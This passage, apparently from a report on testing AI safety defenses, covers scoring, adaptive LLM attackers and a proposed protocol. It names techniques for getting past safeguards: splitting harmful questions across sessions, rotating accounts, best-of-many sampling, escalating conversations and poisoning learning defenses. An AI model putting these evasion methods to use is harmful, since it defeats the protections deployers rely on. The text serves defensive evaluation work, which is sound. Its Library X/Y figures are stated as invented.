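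D-SEC combines security and usability in one score, (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR, where λ is the weight the developer gives to users. The choice of λ can reverse a ranking. Pfister and colleagues compared a strict rule, which blocks a prompt when any of three defenses flags it, with a lenient rule, which blocks it only when all three do. With equal weights, the strict rule scored 0.75 and the lenient rule 0.57. With three-quarters of the weight on users, the strict rule scored 0.68 and the lenient rule 0.78. Testers should therefore publish AFR and SCR as well as the combined score.

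The session completion rate also does not measure damage to the answers. The long instruction shortened GPT-4's median reply to about 85% of its undefended length, even when the model did not refuse.

### Blocking a session after repeated flags

Pfister and colleagues also tested a simple defense that reacts to earlier prompts by ending a session after a set number of flags. With a limit of three, it stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the other defenses.

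Pfister and colleagues got that figure by taking recorded sessions in which the winning prompt had escaped every filter, running all the earlier prompts through the filters again, and counting the flags. The players had not known about any limit and had no reason to avoid flags. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attackers on image classifiers can halve their flagged queries when flags are penalized, so 75% is probably too high for an attacker who knows the rule.

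The cost to users came from constructed sessions, because the data contained only single user prompts. If the defense wrongly flags each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a session of *L* prompts stays below a limit of *T* flags is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{L}{k}p^k(1-p)^{L-k}$$

With GPT-4, the combined defense wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary prompts, but 26.3% of prompts that Pfister and colleagues had written to resemble attacks, such as a homework question about ciphers. For a session of ten prompts and a limit of three flags, the formula gives a completion rate of 99.9% with ordinary prompts and 49% with the attack-like ones. Real users probably fall into both groups. Someone who teaches cryptography would trigger flags often, and an average over all users would hide that.

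Scoring each session separately can also miss attacks spread across sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and send them separately. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of a set of harmful biology questions correctly, mostly because it refused. With the questions split up, the attacker got 50.6% right. Brown and colleagues measure *uplift*, the attacker's success rate minus what a weak, unguarded model achieves alone. To catch such attacks, a defense has to remember an account's queries across sessions, and a test has to count completed tasks. Attackers who rotate accounts may still evade such a defense.

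### Letting the attacker adapt

Gandalf's human players adapted, but gathering thousands of them for every new defense is impractical. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses language models as attackers instead. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, each with a task for the defending model, some text that the attacker controls, and a program that checks whether the attack worked. In one scenario, the attacker writes an author's reply to reviewers and tries to get a rejected paper accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender responded to each attempt.

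Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Jain and colleagues reported a range of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds in their ICML abstract, then revised it to 7.9% to 16.8% in the later full text. The cumulative success rate across all contests rose from 9.0% after ten rounds to 11.4% after 15, so the result depends on the 15-round limit.

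Adaptation mattered more than the number of tries. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no access to that history won none of 36.

The main limitation for testing learning defenses is that the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues let the defender keep the conversation, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell further, to 14.8%, when they told the attacker that the defender would remember.

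A better estimate of the defender's score is 31.5%, not 14.8%, because the new instructions made the attacker weaker against both kinds of defender. Its success rate against the defender that does not remember the conversation fell from 57.4% to 3.7%. Croce and colleagues recommended checking that an adaptive attack beats simpler ones, and this one does not. A stronger attacker might succeed more than 31.5% of the time. The benchmark also does not test defenders that store rules for all later users, which is much more than remembering one conversation.

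### Saying what the score estimates

Two success rates can look comparable but measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the older one on a single reply. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

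A judge's errors can also create a false difference. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems whose true rate is 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it errs in different directions, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen between versions of one learning defense if an update changes the wording of its refusals. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version.

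Automatic checks have similar problems. By Jain and colleagues' main criterion, Opus lost 25 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 lost 30. By a broader criterion that counted forbidden text anywhere in the output, Opus did worse, losing 48 to GPT-5.4's 34.

For defenses made of several layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that testers often confuse:

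- whether the same harmful requests get past two layers when the attacker writes a new prompt for each layer;
- whether two layers fail on exactly the same prompt;
- how often an attacker beats the assembled system.

Deployers use the whole system, and tests of its separate parts predict its performance poorly. For a stack of six safeguards, the single-layer results implied an attack success rate of 47%, but attacks on the whole stack succeeded 57% of the time. After a seventh layer was added, the single-layer results implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Many learning defenses also have several parts, such as a filter, a memory and a judge, so a tester has to attack them together.

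None of these studies follows a defense while it keeps learning from its users and attackers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) recommends that kind of test. Testers would run the defense on a stream of inputs against adaptive attackers and report the detection rate, cumulative harm and long-term usefulness, but the paper gives no formulas or procedure.

### A combined protocol

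The next table assembles a protocol from these proposals and the earlier retests. The last column shows which parts come from the sources and which are synthesis. The protocol as a whole is synthesis, and nobody appears to have run it in full.

| Part | What the tester does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixes the attacker's goal, the success criterion and the number of tries in advance | Chouldechova and colleagues |
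| Learning | Runs the defense with learning off, frozen after learning, and on | On-off tests of SED and *Membrane*; using all three with every attacker is synthesis |
| Attackers | Uses replayed, query-only and fully informed attacks | Carlini and Wagner varied the attacker's knowledge; this set of three is synthesis |
| Budget | Gives each defense's attackers the same calls, accounts, computation and preparation time | Brown and colleagues for calls; the rest is synthesis |
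| Repeats | Changes the order of the stream and the random seeds | Alotaibi and Ahmed for repeated attacks; Chen and colleagues for order |
| Old attacks | Retests them after every update | The version matrix from co-evolution research |
| Users | Mixes legitimate sessions into the stream and counts completed ones | Pfister and colleagues for the measure; mixing the streams is synthesis |
| Timing | Reports first breach, time to repair and cumulative harm | Wang and Luan for cumulative harm; the definitions below are synthesis |

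The tester should compare three versions of the defense: one with learning off, one frozen after a warm-up, and a live one that keeps learning during the attack. The frozen and live versions should learn from the same warm-up stream, and the tester should record any breaches during it. The version with learning off skips the warm-up. The gap between the off and frozen versions then measures the value of the stored lessons, and the gap between the frozen and live versions measures the value of learning during the attack. If the live version started with an empty memory, comparing it with the frozen version would mix the two effects.

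A fair test would include replayed attacks, a query-only attacker and a fully informed attacker. The replayed attacks can come from a public collection such as the one in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which draws on 194,331 crowdsourced attacks. Replaying them is an easy first check. The query-only attacker sees only the defense's replies. The fully informed attacker also has the code, the thresholds and a recent copy of the memory, but not the defense's private randomness. This attacker should sometimes try to poison the defense instead of getting past it.

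A fair test should repeat each attack more than twice, because one or two runs can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well repeated runs of the same attack agreed on which harmful requests succeeded against models with no added safeguards. On one model, the correlation between the first two runs was 0.50. Including a third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, and a conclusion that the first two runs had seemed to support no longer held. With a learning defense, the order of the inputs adds further variation.

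The *time to repair* is more safely measured from a breach until several replays of the attack fail and the saved attacker also fails when it searches again with a fixed budget. A single failed replay is weak evidence of a repair. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks against the same models, which had learned nothing in between, only 67% of the replays worked, so relying on one replay would have wrongly suggested a repair a third of the time.

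The test should mix legitimate sessions and attacks in the same stream, because the defense may learn the wrong lesson from either. The legitimate sessions should include requests that resemble the attacks. To compare two defenses, the tester can adjust their thresholds so that both start with the same rate of false refusals, then report how each rate changes during the test.

*Cumulative harm.* If *b*ₜ is 1 when attack session *t* succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₜ is the severity of the breach, the harm after *T* sessions is

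$$H_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,b_t$$

A plot of this total against time shows whether breaches stop, continue at a steady rate or return in bursts.

### Two defenses that swap places

Suppose a company is choosing between two rule libraries that learn, to add to its existing filter. Library X writes narrow rules quickly, and Library Y writes broad ones slowly. Each test has ten runs of 100 attack sessions, with up to 15 prompts per session. All the numbers are invented. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of attack sessions with at least one successful prompt.

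| Attacker | Library | Learning off | Frozen after learning | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | X | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Replayed | Y | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Query-only | X | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| Query-only | Y | 55% | 30% | 26% |
| Fully informed | X | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Fully informed | Y | 75% | 45% | 40% |

With learning off, the two libraries give the same results because neither contains any rules. X is much better against replayed attacks because its narrow rules match them closely. An informed attacker can read those rules and write attacks that avoid them, so Y is much better in that case.

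In the query-only rows, Y is at 30% and X at 35% when both are frozen, so a tester who used only frozen copies would choose Y. With learning on, X does better because it writes new rules while the attacker is still searching.

The company's choice depends partly on who will attack. If a share *m* of attackers is fully informed and the rest can only send queries, the live success rates are

$$X:\ 20(1-m)+64m,\qquad Y:\ 26(1-m)+40m$$

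The two are equal when *m* is 0.2, so X is the better choice only if fewer than one attacker in five is informed. That share could rise suddenly if someone published X's rules.

The tester also recorded what happened to users and old attacks during the live test against query-only attackers:

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First breach (median over runs) | Prompt 18 | Prompt 24 |
| Time to repair (median) | 3 sessions | 12 sessions |
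| Old attacks that work again at the end | 9 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| User sessions completed, start of test | 97% | 96% |
| User sessions completed, end of test | 95% | 88% |

X repairs weaknesses faster but loses more of its repairs. Y keeps its repairs, but by the end of the test it interrupts 12% of user sessions, up from 4%, and the test does not show whether that rate would level off. A company whose users can rephrase a blocked request might accept these interruptions, but one that protects an emergency service might not.

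The six-point gap between X and Y against query-only attackers comes from 1,000 sessions for each library, but the sessions in one run share a memory, so the tester should compare the ten run averages. If X's averages ranged from 11% to 30% depending on which attacks came first, its lead over Y could be due to the order of the attacks. Attack order would be much harder to credit for X's 24-point deficit against informed attackers.

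### Giving both defenses equally skilled attackers

The protocol equalises budgets, but this does not guarantee equal skill. In Jain and colleagues' contests, a defender's apparent strength depended heavily on which model attacked it. Each cell in the table covers 105 contests.

| Attacker | Success against Opus | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
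| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found GPT-5.4 and Gemini equally robust. With Gemini as the attacker, Gemini looked more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4. Some attackers may also score low because they refuse to write attacks, not because the defense is strong.

In the benchmark's public competition, all the teams used the same underlying model and wrote their own software around it. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points across defenses and by 23.3 points across attackers, so the choice of attacker mattered almost as much as the choice of defense.

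An attack's success depends on more than its compute budget. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated search, but a different attacker with about a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time. Brown and colleagues gave every attack twelve calls per task and found that the best method depended on the target. Splitting up the questions worked best on GPT-5, while gradually escalating a conversation worked best on o3-mini.

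A tester can use several attackers and score each defense against whichever does best. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker, but they also used three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A fair comparison would give the best single attacker as many contests as the three had combined. The tester should also rerun the winning attacker on new sessions, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

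Random assignment helps make comparisons fair when the attackers are human. Gandalf shuffled the order of its three middle levels so that players had similar experience when they reached each one. This makes the results for those levels easier to compare with one another than with the results for the combined defense. Pfister and colleagues still warn against ranking types of defense from their data, because they had spent more effort on the detailed instruction than on the model that checks conversations, and a defense can do worse simply because its builders tuned it less.

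Two further checks seem worthwhile, though neither comes from these studies. The tester could plant a known weakness in each defense and see how long the attackers take to find it. If they find the one in X within an hour and never find the one in Y, they are better at attacking X, and Y's good score is suspect. The tester could also plot attack success against attacker effort for each defense. If a defense's curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the measured success rate is only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, even if the rival's curve has flattened.

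### What it would cost

Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 contests used about 110 million tokens and 104 hours of running time. The hypothetical comparison of X and Y needs 12,000 sessions with adaptive attackers. At the same rate, those sessions would use about 1.4 billion tokens and 1,300 hours, not counting the user sessions, the retests of old attacks and the human checks of the judge.

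Much of this work can run in parallel, since sessions against a frozen copy do not affect one another. Sessions in a live run have to proceed in order, so 100 sessions at 6.6 minutes each take 11 hours, but the ten runs can run in parallel. Slow updates are a bigger obstacle. At Sangfor's pace, a test that covers ten updates would take about a week or more, unless the tester simulates the clock and gives the attacker as many prompts between updates as a real attacker could send in that time.

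A tester who cannot run every combination should drop some attackers before dropping the live condition. Replays take little enough effort to keep, and a defense that fails them needs no further testing. After replays, the most informative tests run the fully informed attacker against the frozen and live versions of the defense, with legitimate users in the stream. Without the query-only attacker, the tester cannot estimate how well the defense handles ordinary outsiders, which matters most for a service with many attackers who are not very skilled.
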